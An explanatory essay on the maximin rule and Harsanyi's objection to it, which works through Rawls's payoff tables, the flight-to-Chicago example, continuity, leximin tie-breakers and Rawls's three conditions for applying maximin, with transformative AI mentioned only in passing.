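# Harsanyi's Objection to Maximin: Tiny Probabilities of Disaster, Rawls's Conditions and Transformative AI

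## What is the maximin rule, and where did Rawls and Harsanyi part ways?

Under the maximin rule, a person who does not know how things will turn out chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s, borrowing from game theory and treating nature as the opponent. It reached philosophy mainly through John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) replied that the rule is irrational, because anyone who took it seriously would refuse an excellent job in another city if there were any chance, however small, that the plane there would crash. Rawls, however, had recommended the rule only for situations with three special features.

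The disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi stems from a general question about how much an improbable disaster should count in a decision. The same question arises with technologies that might go catastrophically wrong, including transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

### Three rules and one table

Decision theorists break a choice into options, states and outcomes. Options are the things the chooser can do. States are the ways the world might turn out, which the chooser can't control. An outcome is what the chooser gets from a given option in a given state. Rawls illustrates this with a small table of three decisions (the options) and three "circumstances" (the states). The entries are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. Each of the last three columns below applies a different rule.

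| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst outcome | Expected gain at 5, 15 and 80 per cent | Expected gain at equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 10.45 | 4.33 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 11.85 | 4.33 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7.55 | 6.33 |

(At least one digital copy of the 1999 edition prints minus 5 in the bottom row. That is almost certainly a slip, because Rawls's own comment is that the worst result of Decision 3 is a gain of five hundred dollars.)

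A maximin chooser looks only at the column of worst outcomes and takes Decision 3. The misprint would not change this choice, since minus 5 is still better than minus 7 or minus 8. The other columns don't matter either, so the chooser would still take Decision 3 if the 14 were 14,000.

Rawls grants that the most natural approach, at first sight, is to compute each decision's expected gain by multiplying each possible gain by its probability and adding the results. His table has no probabilities, so suppose the three circumstances have probabilities of 5, 15 and 80 per cent. The expected gain of Decision 2 is then 0.05 × (−8) + 0.15 × 7 + 0.80 × 14 = 11.85, or $1,185. Decision 1 comes to $1,045 and Decision 3 to $755. Maximin therefore ranks the option with the highest expected gain last, and someone who follows it gives up $430 on average to rule out a loss. Whether that is a bad bargain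 depends on the probabilities. If the other two circumstances keep their relative proportions, Decision 3 also has the highest expected gain once the probability of Circumstance 1 passes about 29 per cent.

Dollars are a crude measure of what a loss means to someone, so expected utility theory instead uses utilities, which are numbers for how much each outcome matters to the chooser. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to assign these numbers. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If a person is indifferent between getting a middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

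This can make an expected-utility chooser very cautious. Suppose someone would lose his home if he lost $700 or more, and so rates any such loss at minus 200, with the other entries unchanged. At the probabilities above, Decision 2 now scores 2.25 and Decision 3 still scores 7.55, so he chooses Decision 3, as a maximin chooser would. But if the probability of Circumstance 1 falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and the difference goes to Circumstance 3, Decision 2 scores 10.81 against 7.67 for Decision 3, and he switches back to Decision 2. A maximin chooser would stay with Decision 3 however small the probability of Circumstance 1 became.

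When nobody can say how likely the circumstances are, an old approach that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace is to treat them all as equally likely. Rawls calls the idea behind it the principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities the same probability when no evidence favours one over another. In the table this leads to Decision 3, the same choice as maximin, but the two rules agree only because of the particular numbers. The misprint would matter here, since with minus 5 in the bottom row Decision 3 would come last.

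Economists distinguish risk from uncertainty, following Frank Knight's work of 1921. Under risk, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known, as in roulette. Under Knightian uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but no well-grounded probabilities can be assigned to them. (Many writers, including Harsanyi, use "uncertainty" more loosely.) Maximin can be applied under Knightian uncertainty because it needs no probabilities. Expected utility theory does need them, and its defenders use subjective probabilities, which are a person's own degrees of confidence and need not rest on observed frequencies. According to Harsanyi, maximin and related rules prevailed from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until theorists noticed how often these rules led to unacceptable decisions and the expected-utility school took over. Whether a rational person can do without subjective probabilities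 is a separate dispute.

### The original position

Rawls and Harsanyi both tried to work out which social arrangements are just by imagining a choice made behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance. In Rawls's version, the original position, people choose principles for their society knowing general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents or aims, so none of them can tailor the principles to their own advantage.

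Harsanyi published a version of this idea before Rawls did. In a 1953 paper that Stewart (2021) quotes in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, he proposed that a judgement about the distribution of income is fully impersonal when the person making it has no idea which income will be their own. The economist William Vickrey had made a similar suggestion in 1945, but Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, notes that Harsanyi said he had reached the idea independently. Daskal dates Rawls's first published version to 1957. Harsanyi gave the example of a rich man who prefers capitalism because he would be a minor official under socialism. This is a personal preference, but the man would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems without knowing his place in either.

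Harsanyi then filled in the ignorance with numbers. In a society of *n* people, the chooser assumes a probability of 1/*n* of being each of them, from the best-off to the worst-off, and of having that person's tastes along with that person's circumstances. If their utilities are *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ, the chooser's expected utility is

(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*,

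which is the average utility of the society. A chooser who maximises expected utility therefore picks the society with the highest average, and the original position becomes an argument for a form of utilitarianism. A second paper, from 1955, added an argument that needs no veil. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk set it out, Harsanyi assumed that individual and moral evaluations both obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. It follows that moral value is a sum of individual utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, credit the two papers with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty.

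Rawls does not dispute the algebra of the equal-chance derivation, and he goes through it himself. He imagines a newcomer deciding which of several societies to enter, then removes the newcomer's knowledge step by step. By the end the newcomer assumes an equal chance of being anyone, and the value of entering a society equals its average utility. Rawls accepts that the original position leads naturally to the average principle if the parties have no aversion to risk and work out likelihoods by the principle of insufficient reason. But he denies that they are entitled to work out likelihoods at all, because his veil of ignorance excludes all knowledge of them. The parties cannot even list the possible states of their society, let alone say how probable each one is.

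Having ruled out averaging, Rawls has the parties start from an equal division, since nobody behind the veil can win special advantages and nobody has a reason to accept less. They then allow departures from equality that leave everyone better off, which in effect gives a veto to those who gain least. This leads to the difference principle, which requires inequalities to benefit the worst-off. It comes after a principle of equal basic liberties and alongside fair equality of opportunity.

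An example with invented numbers shows the two approaches coming apart. Suppose one society would leave its three members at levels of 2, 9 and 13, and another would leave them at 5, 6 and 7. The averages are 8 and 6, so Harsanyi's chooser enters the unequal society. By the difference principle the second is more just, because its worst-off member has 5 and not 2. (This simplifies in one respect. Rawls measures people's positions by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, and not by utility.)

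Harsanyi's step from ignorance to equal probability has many critics. Stewart cites two economists, Ian Little and Jan Graaff, who objected to an earlier argument of this kind on the grounds that nothing follows from complete ignorance but complete ignorance. In a footnote, Harsanyi gave a second defence, that the equal chances can also be read as a purely moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same weight. This seems the better defence, since it makes no claim about what an ignorant person should believe. But if the 1/*n* stands for impartiality, a follower of Rawls can answer that a special concern for the worst-off is impartial too, because it protects whoever turns out to be in that position.

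The gap may be smaller than the example suggests, depending on how utility relates to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, discussing an objection by the economist Amartya Sen, compare a case where two people have five units of well-being each with a case where one has ten and the other zero. Both cases have the same average utility if utility equals well-being, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the equal case has the higher average, about 2.24 against 1.58. Rawls conceded that, for parties with the strong aversion to risk that anyone would feel in the original position, average utility might come so close to the difference principle that simplicity would be the main reason left for choosing his principle.

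### A rule for choice and a principle of justice

Rawls connects his principles to maximin by observing that they are the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign him his place. The parties do not believe in such an enemy, and Rawls offers the comparison as a heuristic for seeing the structure of their problem. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, points out that Rawls did not simply stipulate that the parties reason by maximin, and that Rawls said such a stipulation would have been no argument at all.

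Harsanyi ties maximin more closely to the difference principle. In his reading, people in the original position who use maximin must judge every society as if they were certain to be its worst-off member, and so they arrive at the difference principle. He attacks the rule and the principle with different examples. His example against the principle is a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients, both critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life from the drug. Harsanyi holds that the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, and that this is plainly wrong.

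In the pneumonia case, the doctor knows what the drug will do for each patient and must decide who should get it. The flight to a new job involves uncertainty but only one person, so there is nothing to distribute. Someone could agree with Harsanyi about the flight and still believe that institutions should favour the worst-off, or reject the difference principle and still play safe when the odds are unknown. Rawls also has a reply about the pneumonia patients that doesn't help with the flight. He meant the difference principle to apply to the basic institutions of a society and to representative social positions, not to handing out particular goods to particular people.

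Rawls himself raises a difficulty that shows the same asymmetry. Suppose one option pays either 0 or *n*, and another pays either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin favours the second option for every *n*, even when *n* is a million and the guaranteed minimum is a millionth. Rawls agrees that this becomes irrational at some point. An analogous worry about the difference principle is that a billion dollars for the rich could depend on a penny for the poor. Rawls answers that real societies do not face such choices when equal liberties and fair opportunity are in place. This answer rests on a claim about how economies work, so it does not defend maximin as a general rule.

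Rawls tried to keep the difference principle separate from the maximin rule. He avoided calling the principle the "maximin criterion", partly because the name might suggest that his case for it rested on extreme aversion to risk. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, describes the criterion of fair distribution and the rule for choice as "two very different things" and defends the criterion without using the rule. The article's title shows why readers went on confusing them, and Shenoy and Martin list three of his writings from the 1970s in which he explicitly calls the difference principle a maximin principle. Daskal reports that Rawls, in his 2001 restatement of the theory, admitted that he was partly responsible for the mistaken belief that he had derived the principle from the rule. According to Laden, in *Maximin Principle*, Rawls used the maximin argument in that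 book only to support the principle of equal liberties, and no longer to support the difference principle.

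## What does Harsanyi's flight example show?

In a paper written in May 1973, Harsanyi opened his case against maximin with a choice between two jobs. A New Yorker gets two offers at once. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so she would have to fly there. There is a very small probability that the plane will crash and kill her.

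| | The plane has an accident | The plane has no accident |
|---|---|---|
| Take the New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Take the Chicago job | Death | Excellent job, alive |

The worst outcome in New York is a poor job and the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, so a maximin chooser stays in New York. She would stay even if the Chicago salary were ten times higher or planes crashed only once in a thousand years. Harsanyi calls this "a highly irrational conclusion". He thinks anyone who considers a crash improbable enough and wants the Chicago job enough should get on the plane.

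Harsanyi adds three everyday cases. A person who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit her, or drive over a bridge, because it might collapse, or marry, because the marriage might end in disaster. He remarks that anybody who really lived like this would soon end up in a mental institution. These cases help answer readers who think that refusing the flight is sensible because no job is worth any risk of death. The same readers presumably cross the road to buy a newspaper, and so accept some risk of death for something worth much less than a career.

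### Continuity

Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity, the requirement that a sufficiently likely benefit can outweigh a bad outcome whose probability is small enough. In the example, the Chicago job is better than the New York job, which is better than death. Continuity then requires that the flight still be worth taking at some probability of death above zero. That probability might be one in a hundred for one person and one in a billion for another. A maximin chooser has no such probability. She rates the flight as badly as certain death whether the chance of a crash is one in ten or one in a billion. Her rating jumps to that of the Chicago job only when the chance is exactly zero.

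Continuity in this sense concerns probabilities. Maximin is continuous in how good or bad the outcomes are, as Maskin (1979) makes clear in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*. The paper discusses conditions that the mathematician John Milnor proposed for choices without probabilities. One of these, which maximin meets, requires that if payoffs change gradually and an option is a best choice at every step, it is still a best choice when the payoffs reach their limit. If the injuries from a crash became gradually lighter, a maximin chooser would rate the flight a little higher at each step.

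Continuity is also one of the axioms of expected utility theory, so Harsanyi can't just cite it against someone who rejects that theory. He argues for it here through the examples.

### The break-even probability

Expected utility theory gives an exact answer to how small the crash probability must be. Let *D* be the utility of death, *N* the utility of the New York job, *C* the utility of the Chicago job and *p* the probability of a crash. Staying has a utility of *N*. The expected utility of flying is

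*pD* + (1 − *p*)*C* = *C* − *p*(*C* − *D*).

Flying is better when this is greater than *N*, which means when

*p* < (*C* − *N*)/(*C* − *D*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Its numerator is the gain from having the good job instead of the poor one, and its denominator is that gain plus *N* − *D*, the loss from dying instead of working in New York. The fraction is above zero for anyone who prefers the Chicago job even slightly, as continuity requires.

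Suppose *D* = 0, *N* = 0.999 and *C* = 1. The break-even probability is then 0.001/1, or 1 in 1,000. On the utility scale described earlier, 0.999 means that she is indifferent between the New York job for certain and a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of the Chicago job and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. The break-even probability is therefore the largest risk of death that she herself would accept for the better job. Expected utility theory lets her set this limit anywhere above zero and requires her to compare it with the actual risk.

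The risk per event is the suitable figure for a worry about a single trip, as Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University explained in May 2026 when it published a study of American airline safety. The study estimated fewer than one death per 97 million boardings, according to AvGeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective*. This risk is about 97,000 times lower than 1 in 1,000, so she should fly. The university centre behind the study receives money from Boeing, though AviationPros reports that the company took no part in the research. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT found a similar risk of about one death per 80 million boardings from 2018 to 2022 in the group of countries that includes the United States, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

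Crashes are so rare that a single one can move these rates. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, reports that fatal accidents worldwide fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78 because one accident killed 260 people. This hardly matters for the job offer, because the American estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly 100,000 before she should stay at home.

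Flying was more dangerous when Harsanyi wrote. Barnett and Torra put the worldwide risk at 1 in 350,000 boardings for 1968 to 1977, which is 350 times lower than 1 in 1,000. But if someone cares much less about the difference between the two jobs, so that *N* is 0.999999, her break-even probability is one in a million. She should have refused the flight at the worldwide rate of the 1970s but should take it at today's American rate, while a maximin chooser would refuse it at either rate.

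Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he thinks this happens only when the option it selects has an expected utility as high, or almost as high, as the best one available. In the flight example, the two rules agree once the crash probability is above the break-even point. But "almost as high" is harder to apply than it looks. With the numbers above, refusing the flight never loses more than 0.001 of expected utility. That is the whole difference between a tedious, badly paid job and an excellent one, and it seems trivial only because the scale extends down to death.

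### If New York is dangerous too

The example depends on Harsanyi's bracketed assumption that the person has no chance of dying in the near future except in a plane accident, which is true of nobody. According to Embry-Riddle figures reported by AvGeekery, the yearly risk of dying in a car accident is over 5,800 times the risk of dying in an American airline accident, and the yearly risk of a preventable death at home is over 14,000 times the airline risk. If the example includes risks like these, and they are the same in both cities, the table needs another column for death from other causes.

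| | The plane crashes | An unrelated accident kills her in either city | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the New York job | Poor job, alive | Death | Poor job, alive |
| Take the Chicago job | Death | Death | Excellent job, alive |

Both rows now have the same worst outcome, so a maximin chooser has no reason to refuse the flight or to take it. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, found the same problem in games where the players know nothing about each other's preferences. In one game, two people want to meet and must each pick one of four places on a street. Suppose the first might go to either end, depending on preferences the second doesn't know. Wherever the second goes, the worst outcome is that they miss each other, so maximin leaves the second indifferent between the two ends, where they could meet, and the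 two middle places, where they can't.

Like the flight example, Harsanyi's street and bridge examples depend on the assumption that staying put is perfectly safe. Taken literally, his claim that a maximin chooser could never cross a street holds only under that assumption. A pedestrian could also die of a heart attack on the pavement, and if she takes this into account, maximin allows her to cross.

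This is a weak defence of maximin. The crash probability still makes no difference, and maximin can now allow too much risk instead of too little. A maximin chooser who might die in New York anyway has no objection to boarding a plane that is 99 per cent likely to crash.

Expected utility theory handles the extra column without trouble. Let *q* be the probability of the unrelated fatal accident, and let *p* now be the probability of a crash if no such accident happens. The two expected utilities are

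New York: *qD* + (1 − *q*)*N*

Chicago: *qD* + (1 − *q*)[*pD* + (1 − *p*)*C*]

Both expressions contain the term *qD* and the factor (1 − *q*), so these don't affect the comparison. The break-even probability is still (*C* − *N*)/(*C* − *D*). This seems right, because a danger she faces in either job is no reason to prefer one of them. Maskin calls the general condition independence of non-discriminating states. If all the options turn out equally well in some state, adding that state should not change which option is best. Maximin violates this condition, because adding the middle column turns a firm refusal into a tie.

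The tie is even harder to accept without the flight. Suppose the tedious job and the excellent one are both in New York and carry the same small risk of a fatal accident. Their worst outcomes are equal, so a maximin chooser may take either. But the excellent job is better if she lives and no worse if she dies. It therefore weakly dominates the tedious one, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that choices should respect dominance, and the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. Dominance settles the choice between the two New York jobs but not the flight example, where the New York job is better if the plane crashes and the Chicago job is better if nothing goes wrong.

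### Breaking the tie

The obvious repair is to compare the next-worst outcomes when the worst ones are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. This rule is called lexicographic maximin, or leximin. Harsanyi mentions in a footnote that Rawls favours a similar refinement of the difference principle, which turns to the second-worst-off person when the worst-off fare equally well. Leximin gives the right answer for the two New York jobs. In the three-column table, however, the New York outcomes from worst to best are death, poor job, poor job, and the Chicago outcomes are death, death, excellent job. New York's second-worst outcome is a poor job and Chicago's is death, so someone following leximin stays in New York however small the probability of a crash. Harsanyi's objection therefore applies to leximin too, even without the assumption that New York is safe.

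Leximin has its own problem. Suppose the cities have different dangers, including a traffic accident that would kill her only if she stayed in New York.

| | Crash on take-off | Crash on landing | Fatal traffic accident in New York | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive | Death | Poor job, alive |
| Take the Chicago job | Death | Death | Excellent job, alive | Excellent job, alive |

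As the table stands, two of the Chicago outcomes are deaths and only one of the New York outcomes is, so a leximin chooser stays in New York. But someone could just as well put the two kinds of crash in a single column. Each row would then contain one death, and the chooser would compare the second-worst outcomes, a poor job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. The same chooser would now fly, even though the plane and its risks are unchanged.

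Nehama rejects this way of breaking ties for the same reason, since it can lead a player to act differently in two situations that the player cannot tell apart. In Maskin's results, the conditions that single out leximin include weak dominance and independence of non-discriminating states, both of which plain maximin violates. But leximin violates a condition that plain maximin meets, which is that splitting a state into several identical ones should make no difference. Maskin thinks this condition captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other. A chooser who knows nothing about likelihoods has no basis for counting a crash as one possibility rather than two, so leximin seems to fit worst in the situations for which people proposed maximin.

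Another repair is to break ties by how probable the worst outcome is. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, a paper that derives several decision rules from a generalised notion of utility, describes a form of maximin that does this. The number of columns no longer matters, and the rule takes some account of probabilities. But if the background dangers are the same in both cities, the flight always adds a little to the chance of death, so the chooser never flies. If the dangers differ, she chooses whichever city gives her the lower total risk of dying. The quality of the jobs can matter only if the two risks are exactly equal, and even then it may not. If both jobs are in New York, for example, death is the worst outcome of each and equally probable in each, so this rule too leaves her indifferent between the tedious job and the excellent one.

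Nehama's own rule breaks ties by the best outcome. It considers only the worst and best outcomes of each option, so splitting a column has no effect on it. Nehama proves that it is the finest refinement of maximin that meets three conditions, one of which is that such splits make no difference. In the three-column table both rows contain death, and an excellent job beats a poor one, so the chooser flies. She would also fly if the crash probability were 99 per cent. Nehama intends the rule for people who have no basis for any belief about likelihoods, and expects people with information about likelihoods to use that information, so this result comes from applying the rule outside its intended range. Still, it shows that the choice of tie-breaker can change "never fly" to "always fly" without any new information about the risk of a crash.

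Most people would take an ordinary flight for a much better job but refuse a plane that was likely to crash. Neither plain maximin nor any of the three repairs gives both answers when the background dangers are the same in both cities. So the assumption that New York is perfectly safe limits what the flight example proves about real travellers, but dropping it reveals a second defect in maximin and does little to defend the rule. Harsanyi could also have avoided the assumption by choosing a loss that the safe option excludes, as in Rawls's table of gains and losses, where there is no tie to break. The objection from continuity therefore doesn't require the loss to be death or anyone to be perfectly safe at home, but it does depend on judging maximin as a rule for choices in general, including flights with well-measured risks, and Rawls had recommended it for a much narrower class.

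## When did Rawls say maximin applies, and does the restriction answer Harsanyi?

Rawls restricted the maximin rule before Harsanyi attacked it. In the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He then named three features of a situation that make the rule plausible, which he took from the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965). Harsanyi's critique cites the pages that list these features, so he knew about the restriction when he used the flight example against the rule.

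Harsanyi thought the flight was relevant anyway. The people in the original position must be rational, and he took this to mean that they follow a rule which consistently leads to reasonable decisions under ignorance and uncertainty. A rule that forbids ordinary flights fails this test, even if it works well in one unusual situation. But in 1971 Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, which people can drop when the circumstances change. The flight therefore counts against Rawls only if a rational person must use the same rule everywhere, or if the flight itself has the three features.

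### The three conditions

The probability condition is that knowledge of likelihoods is impossible or, at best, extremely insecure. Maximin ignores likelihoods, so anyone who uses it needs a reason for setting estimates of them aside. Rawls thinks scepticism about such estimates is especially reasonable when the decision is a fundamental one that the chooser has to justify to others. The parties in the original position choose for their descendants as well as for themselves, and behind the veil of ignorance they have no basis for estimates. (The 1971 edition still left them the vaguest knowledge of likelihoods, and the revised edition removed even that.)

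The small-gains condition is that the chooser cares "very little, if anything" for what he might gain above the minimum that maximin secures. Rawls argues that his two principles would guarantee everyone a satisfactory minimum, so the parties may have little reason to try for more. He considers this argument practically decisive if liberty has lexical priority over economic advantages, meaning that no economic gain could make up for any loss of basic liberty. Parties with this ranking would not risk their liberty to get rich.

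The grave-risk condition is that the rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept. Rawls cites the claim that the principle of utility could, under some conditions, justify slavery or serfdom, or at least serious violations of liberty, for the sake of greater benefits to others. He does not try to show that it would, but he thinks parties who already have a satisfactory alternative would be unwise to take the chance.

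Rawls adds that the features work best in combination, and that the paradigm case for maximin has all of them to the highest degree. In 1971 he did not say how far a situation could fall short of this case before maximin stopped applying.

Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, points out that ignorance of likelihoods, Rawls's probability condition, is a reason against trying to maximise expected utility but not a reason for maximin. Someone who knows no probabilities could just as well follow maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Rawls needs some other ground for preferring pessimism to optimism, and it has to come from the size of the gains and losses.

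### The flight under the three conditions

Harsanyi's flight has only one of the three features: the worst outcome, death, is grave. The other two are missing because airlines and regulators have measured crash rates for decades, and Harsanyi stipulates that the Chicago job is much better than the New York one. Rawls could therefore take the Chicago job without contradicting anything he wrote about maximin.

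| | Are the likelihoods unknown? | Is the possible gain small? | Is the possible loss grave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight to Chicago | No | No | Yes |
| Crossing a street | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Marrying | Partly | No | Possibly |
| An untested aircraft and two nearly identical jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Harsanyi's other everyday examples are no stronger as objections to the restricted rule. Marriage comes closest to meeting Rawls's condition that probabilities can't be reliably estimated, since a couple can learn rather little about their own chances from national divorce rates. But it fails the condition that the possible gains matter little to the chooser, because few people marry for a small improvement over staying single.

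The last row varies the flight example so that it has all three features. Suppose the Chicago job is better only because the office has a slightly nicer view, and the only way to get there in time is on a new type of aircraft that has never carried passengers. Staying in New York now seems sensible. For someone who sees almost no difference between the two jobs, as in the earlier example, the break-even probability is one in a million. To board the untested aircraft, she would have to be confident that the risk was smaller than that, and she has no basis for that confidence.

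So, given the restriction, the flight is not a counterexample to Rawls, but borderline cases are still awkward. All three features come in degrees, and someone who uses maximin when they are strong and expected utility when they are weak must switch at some point. If the two rules disagree at that point, a trivial improvement in her information about the aircraft could make her start calculating with odds she had ignored. The switch is harmless only if the rules agree there, which is close to what Harsanyi maintained.

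### Payoffs of 0 and *n*

Rawls himself raised a difficulty for maximin that doesn't depend on known probabilities. It is a choice between an option with a payoff of 0 or *n* and an option with a payoff of 1/*n* or 1. The table below gives the payoffs for *n* = 1,000.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | 1,000 |
| Second option | 0.001 | 1 |

Maximin selects the second option because 0.001 is more than 0. If the figures are dollars, the chooser gives up a chance of an extra $999 to make sure of a tenth of a cent. In the break-even formula, the gain is 999 and the loss is 0.001, so the first option has the higher expected payoff as long as the probability of Circumstance 1 is below 999/999.001, or about 99.9999 per cent. This means that Circumstance 2 needs only a probability of more than about one in a million.

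A person who had no idea of the probabilities would still be foolish to take the second option, the guaranteed tenth of a cent. The example confirms that ignorance of the probabilities cannot justify maximin by itself. Rawls's other two conditions are far from met here, because the possible gain is huge compared with the guaranteed minimum, and getting nothing is hardly worse than getting a tenth of a cent.

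Rawls could have answered this way, but he answered only the parallel worry about the billion dollars and the penny. He denied that a just society would ever face such a choice. He thought that in a competitive economy with open positions, higher rewards for the better-off benefit everyone by paying for training or meeting the needs of organisations, and that the spread of education steadily reduces the inequalities.

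Arrow (1973), an economist, made two objections to this answer in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*. He took Rawls to be assuming that the fortunes of rich and poor rise together, and found this plainly false, since a government can cut top income tax rates and welfare payments at the same time. If the assumption were true, the difference principle would recommend the same policies as maximizing total utility, and the contrast Rawls carefully drew between them would disappear. Arrow also described a case in which the difference principle looks unacceptable, where a medical procedure could keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduced everyone else to poverty.

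The second half of Arrow's dilemma seems too quick. Rawls had written in 1971 that gains to the better-off help the worst-off "up to a certain point anyway", and beyond that point the two principles could still diverge. But Rawls did change the passage. In the first edition, the situation of the worst-off improves continuously as the expectations of the better-off rise. In the revised edition, we raise the expectations of the better-off only in ways required to improve the situation of the worst-off. The revised version is a statement of what his principles permit, no longer a prediction of how an economy behaves, so Arrow's tax-cut example does not refute it. It also gives less support to the claim that the billion-dollar cases cannot arise.

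### Is maximin only for large-scale questions?

Harsanyi had given other cases against the difference principle besides the doctor with one dose of antibiotic. In one, a society of two people has met everyone's material needs and has a surplus that it cannot divide. It can use the surplus to teach higher mathematics to one of them, who has exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or to give remedial training to the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces. Harsanyi holds that the difference principle requires the remedial training and that common sense favours teaching the mathematics. He adds that the principle would require a society to fund a treatment that very slightly improved one person's condition, even if the society had to deny higher education to many of its most gifted members to do so.

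Rawls replied in 1974, in the same article that separated the rule for choice from the criterion of fair distribution. He said the criterion was "a macro not a micro principle", as Harsanyi quotes him, and was not meant for small-scale situations such as how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat its students.

In a postscript added before his paper appeared in 1975, Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He argued that his examples have nothing to do with scale. A country with too few doctors must decide whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and in any major country that decision would affect several hundred thousand people. The same is true of dividing an education budget between highly gifted students and students who could gain only minor benefits. He also asked whether Rawls believed that different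 basic moral principles apply above and below some number of people *x*, and what could possibly determine that number.

The enlarged examples are effective because a national policy on who gets medical care looks like the kind of institution to which Rawls's principles should apply. The question about *x* is less effective, because the distinction between choosing institutions and handing out particular goods, which Arrow had also noted, does not depend on the number of people. A village of two hundred can have a constitution, and allocating airline seats is still handing out particular goods even when there are millions of passengers. But Rawls invited the misunderstanding by putting his point in terms of scale.

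This exchange does not settle the flight example. A government deciding whether to allow commercial aviation would face Harsanyi's choice on a very large scale, and it would still have measured crash rates and large gains to consider. To explain why it should not ban aviation, Rawls has to appeal to the three conditions, not to the size of the decision.

At the end of his postscript, Harsanyi concedes that the difference principle is a useful approximation in fields such as taxation, where it needs less information about people's utilities than a utilitarian calculation does. If a study based on it puts the best top rate of income tax at 50 per cent, a utilitarian can infer that the rate should be no higher than 50 per cent, and probably a little lower. Harsanyi suggests that he would not have complained if Rawls had claimed only this much.

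### Rawls's restatement of 2001

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) revisited the three conditions and Harsanyi's objection. He denied ever having proposed maximin as a general principle of rational decision. Such a proposal, he wrote, "would be simply irrational, as Harsanyi argues", and there had never been any disagreement about this. Rawls therefore accepted that Harsanyi's flight example counts against maximin as a general principle, but denied that it counts against his own view.

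Rawls's restated probability condition is that the parties have no reliable basis for estimating the probabilities of the social circumstances that affect people's fundamental interests. It holds fully when the concept of probability does not apply. Rawls now calls the best worst outcome the guaranteeable level. The grave-risk condition is that the worst outcomes of all the other options are significantly below this level, and it holds fully when those outcomes are altogether intolerable.

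The small-gains condition changed more. In 1971 it described how little the chooser cares about getting more than the minimum. In 2001 Rawls ties it to how good the minimum is. It holds when the guaranteeable level is "quite satisfactory", and holds fully when that level is completely satisfactory. Rawls says he had never stated this point expressly in the earlier book, and that the omission misled readers. Someone can meet the 2001 version without meeting the 1971 one, since she can find her salary quite satisfactory and still want a much larger one.

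Hubin had shown how demanding the original version was. For people to care very little about any gain above the minimum, however large, the value of further gains must shrink so fast that all of them together add almost nothing. Hubin expresses this by requiring each increase to be worth at least as much as all later increases combined. Income doesn't seem to work like that. Most Americans, he observes, are well above any reasonable minimum, yet they do not regard a raise of $5,000 as only insignificantly better than one of $500. People will want more than a minimum that is low enough to guarantee. Rawls could raise it until nobody would care about more, but then he could no longer assume that a society of moderate scarcity can guarantee it to everyone.

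Hubin also considers the philosopher R. M. Hare's proposal that the parties could secure the minimum for everyone and then maximise utility above it. Suppose the required minimum is 5 and two principles would leave people at the following levels.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principle | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Second principle | 5 | 5 | 36 |

Both principles guarantee the minimum, but Rawls's leximin-style refinement of the difference principle selects the first because 6 is more than 5. Someone who cares little for gains above 5 has no reason to insist on that extra unit, let alone to give up 28 units in Circumstance 3 for it. The small-gains condition therefore cannot support this refinement.

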